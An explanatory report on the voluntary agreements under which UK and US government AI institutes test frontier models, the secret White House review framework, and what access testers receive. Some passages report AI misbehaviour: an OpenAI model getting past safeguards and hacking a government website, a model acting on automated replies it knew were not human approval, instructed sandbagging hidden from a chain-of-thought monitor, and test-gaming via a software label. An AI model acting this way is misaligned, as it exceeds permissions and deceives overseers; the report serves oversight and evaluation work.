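# What government AI institutes receive under voluntary pre-deployment agreements with AI developers

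## The two institutes and the comparison with bank supervision

Two government bodies, the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, test AI models, sometimes before their public release. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide the models under voluntary agreements. Neither body can block a release or order a developer to submit a model. Some people who want closer oversight of AI cite bank supervision as an example to follow, because a supervisor can read a bank's internal documents on its risks and question the staff who wrote them.

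### Models, safeguards and tests

An AI model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of data, and a frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Which models qualify changes with every major release, so a government that wants a fixed category has to define one. President Trump created the category of "covered frontier model" in an order of 2 June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles US signals intelligence, decides which models belong in it, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

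Safeguards are the training and filters that stop a model from giving harmful help. If a user asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen, the model may refuse because its developer trained it to, or a separate filter may catch the request first. A refusal shows a tester that the safeguards worked on that attempt, but not what the model could do for someone who got around them. Developers therefore "frequently" give CAISI versions with some or all safeguards removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

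Pre-deployment testing means testing by outsiders before a model's public release. The testers set the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network or solving a laboratory problem that would normally take an experienced biologist, and score the results. The developer's own staff may have been using the model for some time before the public release, and selected customers may have it too. The developer usually writes and publishes a system card with the release, which reports its tests and safety measures and sometimes summarises what outside testers found.

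### Where the institutes sit in government

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On its website, it calls itself a research organisation with a mission to equip governments "with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". It has over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and offers recruits "priority access to top models". Much of its work needs no special permission from a developer. For example, it has compared the hacking abilities of models that anyone can download with those of closed commercial ones.

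AISI's influence comes largely from its advice. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AISI believes, without being certain, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them (WSOC-TV, 2026, carrying an Associated Press report). The prime minister's attention is useful to AISI, but it gives the institute no power over a particular release.

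CAISI is part of NIST, a Department of Commerce agency that works mainly on measurement and technical standards. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, whose title uses a newer name for CAISI, lists its tasks. They include setting up "voluntary agreements" with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with priority given to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI also assesses foreign systems and represents US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This last task is an odd one for a safety tester because it involves promoting the industry whose products CAISI tests.

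In May 2026 CAISI still had no permanent legal standing, and bills to give it one had not passed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Trump's June order added a framework under which developers may offer the government early access, but it expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*.

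The US government still has power over AI developers. In the same month, it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, citing national security, as Reuters reported in *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*. A developer that deals with CAISI knows that other parts of the government can issue orders that CAISI cannot, and this may well affect how its lawyers interpret "voluntary".

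### From Bletchley to the agreements of May 2026

Both institutes date from November 2023. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at the international AI safety summit it held at Bletchley Park, and the Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute the same week. For a time, the US also required developers to share safety test results with the federal government. The Trump administration cancelled that requirement (Associated Press, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*), but the voluntary route remained.

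That route had opened in August 2024, when the US institute announced its first research and testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Both institutes changed their names in 2025. In February, the UK replaced "Safety" with "Security" to signal a focus on national security and crime. In June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US institute into CAISI and kept it within NIST (NIST, 2025). At an awards ceremony a few days earlier, Lutnick had said he wanted a place where people could ask whether a model was safe, but added "we're not going to regulate it" (quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Although the rhetoric changed, Tom's Hardware judged in 2026 that the core function, evaluating models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, had stayed largely the same.

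On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. By then it had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the new administration's priorities, according to the government-technology outlet MeriTalk. CAISI also said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. That figure appears to include assessments done after release as well as pre-deployment tests.

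| Developer | Agreement with CAISI |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2024, renegotiated by May 2026 |
| OpenAI | August 2024, renegotiated by May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 5 May 2026 |
| Microsoft | 5 May 2026 |
| xAI | 5 May 2026 |
| Meta | None by 23 June 2026 |

Reuters, citing the New York Times, reported that Meta was the only major US developer without an agreement and that the administration was pressing it to submit its models. Meta said it hoped to sign soon. Seven weeks earlier, in May, Tom's Hardware had prematurely concluded that every major US developer was taking part.

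AISI's dealings with developers are less uniform. For example, AISI describes on its website a research memorandum with Google DeepMind that expands an existing collaboration. A research memorandum is not the same as a promise to submit each new model for testing, so the number of signed documents is a poor guide to how many models AISI sees.

The US body has since changed its name again. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications (MeriTalk, *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*). By 12 October the press was calling CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and NIST uses that name on its site. The order very probably explains the change. The agreements all predate the change, and most of the record uses the name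 CAISI.

### Budgets and independence

CAISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. That would put AISI's budget at around $80 million. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government promised AISI a further £120 million on 24 October 2026, which is set to widen the gap. AFP did not say what period the money covers, so it can't be converted into an annual figure. Because a pound is worth more than a dollar, the increase exceeds twelve years of CAISI's current funding.

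The budget ratio probably overstates the difference in testing effort. Evaluators from across the US government may join CAISI's tests, and CAISI convenes a taskforce of national security experts from other agencies, whose salaries presumably come from other budgets. AISI has eight times the money but, like CAISI, still needs the developer's consent to test a model. Money matters more for how many tests the staff can run in the days they have with a model, and for whether the institutes can keep people whom the developers would gladly hire.

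Turnover has hurt CAISI as well. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, became director and lost the post after four days. According to Tom's Hardware, the Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months and that the head of NIST has also served as acting director since.

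The same report contains two more serious claims. One is that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress began asking in August why its reports on the safety of particular AI systems had ceased. NIST does list guidance, issued under CAISI's new name, on handling incidents during the training and evaluation of models, but this advice to developers doesn't replace test results on a named model.

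The other claim concerns who gives CAISI its instructions. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. In October, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) had relayed a report by the news site The Information of a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others expect the move to bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money, and both could be right. The evidence for the reporting arrangement is anonymous and second-hand, but if it is accurate, a developer that gives CAISI an unreleased model can no longer assume that only technical staff will discuss the results.

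### Examining a firm and examining a product

A bank supervisor, such as the Prudential Regulation Authority in the UK or the Federal Reserve in the US, examines a firm and how it manages risk. Its staff ask whether the bank could absorb heavy losses, whether the board understands the risks the bank is running, and whether the employees whose job is to challenge the lenders and traders do so. They have a legal right to the documents and people they need to answer these questions, but they do not approve each loan. An AI institute mostly examines a product. Its staff receive a model, set it tasks and record how it performs. They may discover that the model can guide a novice through a dangerous experiment and still not know who in the company was aware of this, what that person advised, or whether anyone listened.

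The Associated Press uses a different comparison, the crash test. The US road safety agency drives cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the results and prescribes national standards. This describes an AI institute's daily work better than bank supervision does, though CAISI doesn't prescribe anything.

The comparison with banks persists partly because a frontier developer, like a bank, is a private company whose mistakes can harm people who never dealt with it, and it knows far more about its own risks than any outsider can work out from its products. The incidents of 2026 have strengthened the case for the comparison. AFP reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing, and that an OpenAI model got past its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. Testing a nearly finished model comes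 too late to prevent an incident during training. An examiner would look at the firm itself and ask who was watching the training run, what alarms they had, and who had the authority to stop it.

Developers have also begun to promise some of the checks that banks have. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety, and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). A bank's supervisor can read what its auditor and board committee produce. The accord is voluntary, and David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that it was "no substitute for hard law".

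The comparison could still mislead. Bank supervisors work with measures that took decades to settle, such as the ratio of a bank's capital to its risky assets. There is no agreed measure of the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, so an outsider may learn less from a developer's internal risk papers than from a bank's. Some dangers also come from the model itself, and a good test reveals more about those than committee minutes do. Full access also does not guarantee action. Federal Reserve staff had identified weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank well before it collapsed in March 2023. Finally, developers may already give the institutes, out of goodwill or self-interest, much of what a bank supervisor obtains by right. Whether they do depends on what the agreements provide for and what developers have actually shared.

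## The terms of the agreements and what binds developers

The UK government has published three memoranda that it signed with AI developers. NIST has announced five agreements but has not published their text, so outsiders know the American terms only from NIST's summaries. Some laws require developers to disclose information about risk, but those laws are separate from these agreements.

### The UK memoranda

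Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on 13 February 2025. Most of it concerns the use of AI in public services and the economy, such as helping citizens find government information online and supporting start-ups. Only one sentence mentions AISI. In it, the government and Anthropic undertake to "continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The memorandum contains no promise of access to any model.

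The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (July 2025) is looser still. OpenAI and the government "will collaborate" to understand capabilities and security risks, but all the specific proposals follow the words "may include", so none of them is a commitment. They range from a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI to joint research on safety. The memorandum again does not promise model access.

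In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), Google DeepMind agrees to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". It also agrees to exchange more technical information with AISI, including on signs that AI progress is speeding up and on emerging security risks. This goes well beyond what Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to. The memorandum also gives British scientists "priority access" to research tools such as AlphaEvolve, where the phrase probably means little more than getting access before other users. It does not define "priority", mention release dates or specify which version of a model AISI gets, so Google DeepMind could give AISI a model on the day of its release and still argue that it had kept the agreement.

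The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda are both "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements", and Google DeepMind's has almost the same wording, so neither side could sue the other for ignoring them. They allow for separate binding contracts, such as a nondisclosure agreement for a particular test, but neither the government nor the developers have published any. Google DeepMind's memorandum runs for 36 months from the last signature, until about the end of 2028. The other two have no end date. None of the three sets out a notice period or a procedure for disputes.

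The AI Security Institute (AISI) has two further arrangements whose terms are not public. Its separate research memorandum with Google DeepMind covers shared data and ideas, joint publications and dedicated collaboration between the two teams, according to AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. The first topics are monitoring a model's chain of thought, which is the intermediate reasoning text it writes before an answer, and studying AI's effect on the economy. In the announcement, AISI treats model testing as existing work that the memorandum builds on.

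The arrangement with Microsoft dates from May 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes work on methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and research into how chatbots respond to users in sensitive situations. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announces the company's British and American agreements together. It introduces both as including work to test Microsoft's frontier models, but its description of the work with AISI mentions only research. It is unclear whether AISI will have access to unreleased Microsoft models.

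In practice, the AI Security Institute (AISI) receives more than its written agreements provide for. It has said that Anthropic and OpenAI both gave it in-depth access to their models, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. A developer could cut back to the written minimum without breaking its memorandum. The government might find it awkward to complain, because the department that signed on AISI's behalf also wants these companies as suppliers and investors. The department is exploring a version of Google's Gemini for government use and a role for OpenAI in the UK's "AI Growth Zones".

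### The US agreements

The August 2024 agreements were also memoranda of understanding. NIST wrote in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that each one "establishes the framework" for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute also planned to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on safety improvements and to work on recommendations with its British counterpart, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024).

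On its face, this is a firmer commitment than Anthropic or OpenAI later made in the UK, because it covers models and mentions the period before release. But a developer could say that a substantial update to an existing model is not a "major" new model, and NIST did not say who decides. NIST also did not specify the legal force of the memoranda. A news report, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024), described them as non-binding, as memoranda of understanding usually are.

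NIST's announcement of 5 May 2026 is vaguer about legal form. It refers only to "agreements" that "enable" the government to evaluate models before the public can use them and to assess them afterwards. This wording leaves unclear whether developers must submit anything. NIST also said the agreements were drafted with the flexibility needed to respond to advances in AI. That flexibility is sensible because a test can become useless within a year, but it also makes any obligation harder to enforce.

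The renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI reflect the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy, but NIST did not say which clauses changed. The stated purposes include "voluntary product improvements" and helping the government clearly understand international competition in AI, which gives some idea of the new emphasis. If improvements are voluntary, the developer decides what to do about a finding.

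The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where testers can presumably use secret material that they could never send to a company's servers. Participating staff from other agencies give regular feedback through TRAINS, CAISI's taskforce of national security experts. A developer that signs with a small standards body may therefore be showing its model to people from several larger agencies. The terms governing what those people may do with what they learn are among the more important in the agreements, but they are unpublished.

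### The June 2026 order

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opened another route to unreleased models, and CAISI does not run it. Trump gave the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They had to consult several other officials, including the commerce secretary acting through the head of NIST. The order does not name CAISI or refer to its agreements with developers.

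The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of models and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other "trusted partners";
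- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order's threshold is based on cyber capability, so a model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking would apparently fall outside the order. CAISI's own agreements would then be the only route to testing before release.

The order is much more specific about protecting developers than about what testers get. Access must come with appropriate requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order has no equivalent list of what testers must receive, and it does not require a version with reduced safeguards, any technical documents or the developer's own test results. The agencies could have added such terms to the framework, but the public cannot check whether they did.

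### Who saw the framework

According to a White House official cited in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the framework was complete by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through it with a larger group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

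Accounts differ slightly on how much the companies knew beforehand. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see the details on the morning of the briefing. Perhaps the three that commented on a draft had seen an early or partial version. Either way, some of the companies most likely to have their models tested had a chance to influence the terms, while outside researchers did not get to read them.

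People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks (*Scoop*, 2026). It excludes open models, which anyone can download and run, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The exclusion makes some practical sense, since a developer can't withdraw an open model after release and many open models come from abroad. But it leaves a large gap if an open model becomes good enough at hacking to pose a security risk.

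Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but that much of the industry still did not know the thresholds, the models covered or the trusted partners. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the companies that had read the rules were the big ones. A large developer that knows roughly where the threshold is can plan a release around it, while a smaller one has to guess or reveal its plans by asking officials. This complaint is fair, but how much it matters depends on how many small companies are close to the threshold. There may be very few, because training a state-of-the-art model costs so much.

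### Why the framework is secret

TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the White House cited national security, arguing that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that the tests can contain classified information. A spokesperson also said of unclassified material, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That remark does not explain what harm publishing unclassified material would do.

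A columnist in Semafor's *View* made a better argument. He doubted that anyone could yet certify a model as safe, and thought the real use of the reviews was to give the US government a head start on what was coming. That could help it with cyber attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. If he is right, the reviews are closer to intelligence gathering than to product safety, and the public has less reason to be reassured by them.

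CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework by 10 September 2026. The order also doesn't require the government to publish its results or name the developers that take part. Without the framework, outsiders who hear that a model was reviewed can't tell what the review involved.

Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues for publication. An evaluation is useful to the public because someone other than the developer checks the developer's claims. If nobody knows who the evaluators are, what criteria they use or whether they are competent, the public has to take the word of the White House and the companies. Secrecy also invites suspicion of favouritism when a model passes and of political punishment when it fails. The author accepts that details useful to an attacker should stay classified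 but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model.

If this means publishing every threshold, it seems only partly right to me, because a rival government would learn from a precise threshold what the National Security Agency considers dangerous.

 

An attacker would probably not benefit from knowing the terms of participation, such as how long the government keeps a model or which developer documents it receives.

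On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over the use of executive power, requested the text of the framework, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the programme, according to its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the group sued four agencies on 1 September. The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

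The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said in a letter of 30 October that it had found 30 records on the AI pre-release review framework, 60 pages in all, and was withholding every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter and the accompanying index of documents. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. The government cited a draft executive order from May as the legal authority for the framework, and withheld that order too.

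The government is withholding the framework partly under the national security exemption, which applies to classified information. This appears to conflict with the spokesperson's remark about unclassified material, although the spokesperson did not say which documents were unclassified. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims.

### What protects the information developers share

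The three British memoranda contain no confidentiality clause. Google DeepMind's memorandum has a data clause, but it covers privacy law and the sharing of personal data, not trade secrets or unreleased models. Any contractual protection for those must be in unpublished documents.

The October index reveals more about the American side. Besides the framework and the draft order, it lists 28 records that identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. Nearly all are emails to AI developers. The government withheld the records under the exemptions for national security and confidential commercial information, and under a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. It explained that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists that developers had submitted. So developers have given the White House at least some commercial information along with access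 to models, and the government has been willing to defend the secrecy of that information in litigation.

Some of that protection may be less secure than it looks. Protect Democracy noted in its complaint that Congress would need to renew certain statutory protections as early as 30 September 2026. The government says these protections are necessary for GOLD EAGLE, which appears to be the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June order directed the Treasury to set up. In its letter a month after the 30 September date, the government was still relying on the 2015 law.

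The order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States or its employees. If an official leaked details of an unreleased model, the developer would have to rely on its own contract or on some other law.

### If a developer declines

A developer that signed a memorandum and then released a new model in the UK without first showing it to AISI would not breach anything enforceable in the memorandum. It would owe no penalty and would not have to give notice or reasons. For Google DeepMind, the government has also ruled out an obvious commercial response by saying that participation "will neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in competitive processes. AISI could still test the model after release, and ministers could complain.

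In the US, NIST's announcements mention no penalty either. The unpublished agreements might require a developer to give notice before it stops cooperating, or might let either side leave at will. The June order adds no penalty. It leaves unclear whether the National Security Agency could designate a model whose developer never volunteered it, but designation would not require the developer to submit the model or delay its release.

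Some critics think this understates the pressure. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Allen claims that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. This misdescribes the order, which expressly gives no authority for compulsory licensing. It is more plausible as an account of how a company might behave, since one that wants government contracts or wants to avoid trouble with officials may not want to risk refusing.

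However, the treatment of individual companies does not show a clear penalty for staying out. Meta had no agreement with CAISI in late June 2026, but Semafor reported that by August it was among the companies awaiting the White House briefing. Anthropic had cooperated since 2024 but was still subject to the order on foreign nationals' access, which was reportedly issued for national security reasons rather than over a refusal to allow testing.

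A developer that joins the framework also accepts some government involvement in choosing its early customers, while the order lets a developer that stays out choose them without asking anyone. The emails about trusted partners run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials had begun clearing partners more than a month before the framework was complete.

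## The model versions and technical documents testers receive

Few of the agreements' terms are public, so the best evidence of what developers hand over is what they and the institutes publish after testing. OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with AISI and CAISI in September 2025, and OpenAI has since described AISI's tests of a 2026 model. Government testers clearly get more than ordinary customers do. They have used models with safeguards removed, read a model's reasoning and studied confidential descriptions of filters. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the testers have examined a model's internal workings, and there is little sign that they know much about how developers trained the models.

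### What testers learn from each form of access

In the most limited form of access, testers query the finished product as a customer would. This can be enough to find serious faults. CAISI found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Early access helped CAISI understand how the system fitted together, but it tested its attacks on the released version.

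Testers who receive only the finished product can miss a lot, though. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share the same underlying model, but Fable, the version on general sale, blocks some work that vetted researchers can do with Mythos (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). A tester who had only Fable would learn much more about the blocks than about the abilities behind them. Limits on how many queries a customer can send may also leave a tester with too few results for a sound statistical conclusion (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*).

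A reduced-safeguard model refuses or blocks fewer requests. It may be a "helpful-only" model, which has not had the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, or the ordinary model with its separate filters switched off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how refusals can affect a test result. OpenAI gave Astra, its flagship model, 60 multiple-choice questions on the hands-on knowledge needed to create a biological weapon. Astra scored 63%, well below the expert baseline of 80%, but it declined to answer some questions fully. If each of those counts as correct, the score rises by 16 questions to 90%, which is above the baseline. OpenAI uses the higher score to be cautious, but testers with a model that answered every question could measure its score directly.

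The chain of thought helps testers work out why a model behaved as it did. A low score can mean that the model lacked the skill, refused or held back on purpose, and the answer alone may look the same in all three cases. AISI used Astra's chain of thought in this way when it tested the model in simulated hacking exercises. Astra often asked the user for permission to act, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In some of those cases, its chain of thought showed that it had recognised the replies as automated rather than mistaking them for a person's approval.

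Reading a model's reasoning can also expose a bad test. In one OpenAI test, Astra had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many would. OpenAI learned from the transcripts that some interim versions had worked out the number from a label in the test's software. It has since retired the test, partly for that reason.

However, the chain of thought is becoming a less reliable guide. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate failures, but nearly all of those by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The result doesn't show that Astra would do this without being instructed to, but it does mean that an innocent-looking chain of thought from Astra is weaker evidence than one from an older model.

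Testers may also receive the outputs of a developer's safeguards. Many developers use classifiers, separate programs that score a prompt or an answer for signs of harm and can trigger a block. Customers see only whether a request got through, but testers who can see the scores know how close each attempt came and can focus their time on the weakest areas. Government testers had direct access to these scores, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Similarly, OpenAI gave AISI the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations for misuse, which can show why a monitor missed something.

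Government testers have less time than a determined attacker, who can keep trying for as long as the product is on sale. Giving testers information that real attackers lack seems a reasonable way to make up for this. However, the number of vulnerabilities testers find may exaggerate the danger from ordinary users, since OpenAI says that AISI found certain failures that a malicious user would have had much more trouble finding.

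Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Testers who can fine-tune a model on their own data can check whether a little extra training brings out an ability that prompts alone did not. Testers who can't may not know whether a model that does poorly lacks the ability or only needs some extra training to show it. Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning especially valuable for testing models that customers can also fine-tune, since a customer could bring out the same ability.

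At a similar level of access, a tester may see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each word or part of a word. These help testers measure rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who can only read answers needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). With log-probabilities, the tester can often calculate the likelihood of a particular short answer directly. Developers have a reason to be wary of sharing them, because outsiders can use them to infer a model's size and parts of its design.

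The deepest access is to a model's internals. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and activations are the numbers it computes from them as it processes a text. A tester who can read activations can look for patterns, such as those associated with lying, which might appear even when the chain of thought shows no sign of lying. Gradients show how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output, so a tester can search for failures systematically. Some faults are very hard to find without access to internals. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. A tester who only questioned the model could easily miss it, even with all the training data.

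Testers don't need their own copy of the weights for this work. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let testers run agreed operations through an interface, or invite them to its offices. The classified testing that CAISI's agreements support may need a copy on a government-approved system, since the test material is secret. Even then, testers could run the model without permission to examine its internals.

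### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine these forms of access into three levels, AL1 to AL3. They wanted to define the "appropriate" access for outside evaluators that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for, but the levels suit government testers equally well. Each level covers the model, information about it and the time for testing, and each higher level includes everything in the one below.

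| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release; versions from different points in training; helpful-only versions; chain of thought; ability to switch filters on and off | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data; control over how the model selects words; log-probabilities; classifier responses | Activations, gradients and raw output scores; fine-tuning towards an objective the tester defines; direct use of the classifiers |
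| Training | Excluded topics and sources; sensitive topics included; intended behaviour; subjects covered in fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing further | Detailed contents of the datasets; how the developer selected the data and made it safe |
| Deployment | The developer's standing instructions to the model; the tools and permissions it has | Configuration of tools and data connections; settings used when the model runs | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
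| Internal tests | Statements about the results, including conflicting ones | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts; analysis of how well safeguards work |
| Safeguards | List of safeguards; design and performance of filters | Nothing further | Filter thresholds; safety training data; rules on employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | No change | More than 20 business days |

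AL1 gives testers more than its short description, "black-box model access and minimal information", suggests. Black-box access means that testers see what goes into and comes out of a model but nothing in between. AL1 already adds helpful-only models, the chain of thought and the design of the filters. Charnock and colleagues include that much about safeguards because the European code expects outside evaluators to judge whether the safeguards work.

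A developer can meet AL1's requirement for information about internal tests with little more than a yes or no. OpenAI once told METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. Such a statement is useful if the company is careful and honest, but a tester can't check it without seeing the results.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and models that pose little risk, and AL2 for models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones. AL3 might suit a model with such a large increase in capability that the decision to release it depends on the evaluation. They think developers could provide AL2 now, because it is unlikely to create significant security risks, and measures such as nondisclosure agreements and controlled interfaces could probably address any that remain. Some developers have already offered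 parts of AL2, such as fine-tuning and log-probabilities. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried AL3's full access to internals on a closed model, but they relied on public information, so private arrangements may have gone further.

Generous access of one kind only partly makes up for a lack of another. Log-probabilities can save time by reducing the number of queries, and good documents can help testers interpret results sooner. But testers with only a few days to read a large set of documents will get little use from it, and a backdoor is hard to find from outside the model even with extensive documentation.

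### What OpenAI and Anthropic shared in 2025

In May 2025, AISI, which was already working with OpenAI, began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models with certain protections removed, and access to the monitors' chain of thought. It also turned off particular safeguards on request, so that AISI could test one part of the system at a time, and built special configurations in response to AISI's findings. OpenAI suspended its system for banning accounts, which would otherwise probably have locked out testers for sending harmful requests.

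OpenAI describes CAISI's access much more briefly. It had worked with CAISI for more than a year on evaluating its models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, but it does not say which versions it provided. The only specific access it mentions is to ChatGPT Agent before release. CAISI may well have received more, since NIST says developers often give it models with reduced safeguards, but NIST does not name those developers.

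Anthropic, by contrast, describes in detail what it shared but rarely says which institute received it. Both institutes tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to catch attempts to get around its safeguards, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Government testers also had models with protections ranging from none to the full set, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then see how well it worked as Anthropic added safeguards. The helpful-only versions also served as a reference for judging how harmful an answer was.

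Both governments backed up these accounts. NIST (2025) referred readers to the two companies' posts and credited CAISI's research with concrete security improvements. The AI Security Institute wrote in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that the access was necessary for its work. Neither government published a list of what it had received, so the detail still comes from companies that have an interest in appearing open.

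Most of what the companies list helps testers find weaknesses in safeguards. Developers benefit from this because they get free expert help fixing those weaknesses before criminals find them. They have less to gain from letting outsiders check their claims about the model itself, which may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic list so much about filters and nothing about fine-tuning, log-probabilities or activations. Another possible reason is that the institutes didn't need those three things for this work, which was mainly about safeguards.

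### What AISI received in 2026

OpenAI described two sets of AISI tests on GPT-6 Astra. One examined whether Astra would take unauthorised actions or sabotage safety research, and the other examined whether a monitor could follow its reasoning. AISI had access to Astra's raw chain of thought, which customers don't normally see. AISI also measured how hard a maths problem Astra could solve without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has no current plans to let customers turn reasoning off, so AISI presumably had a setting that the public lacks.

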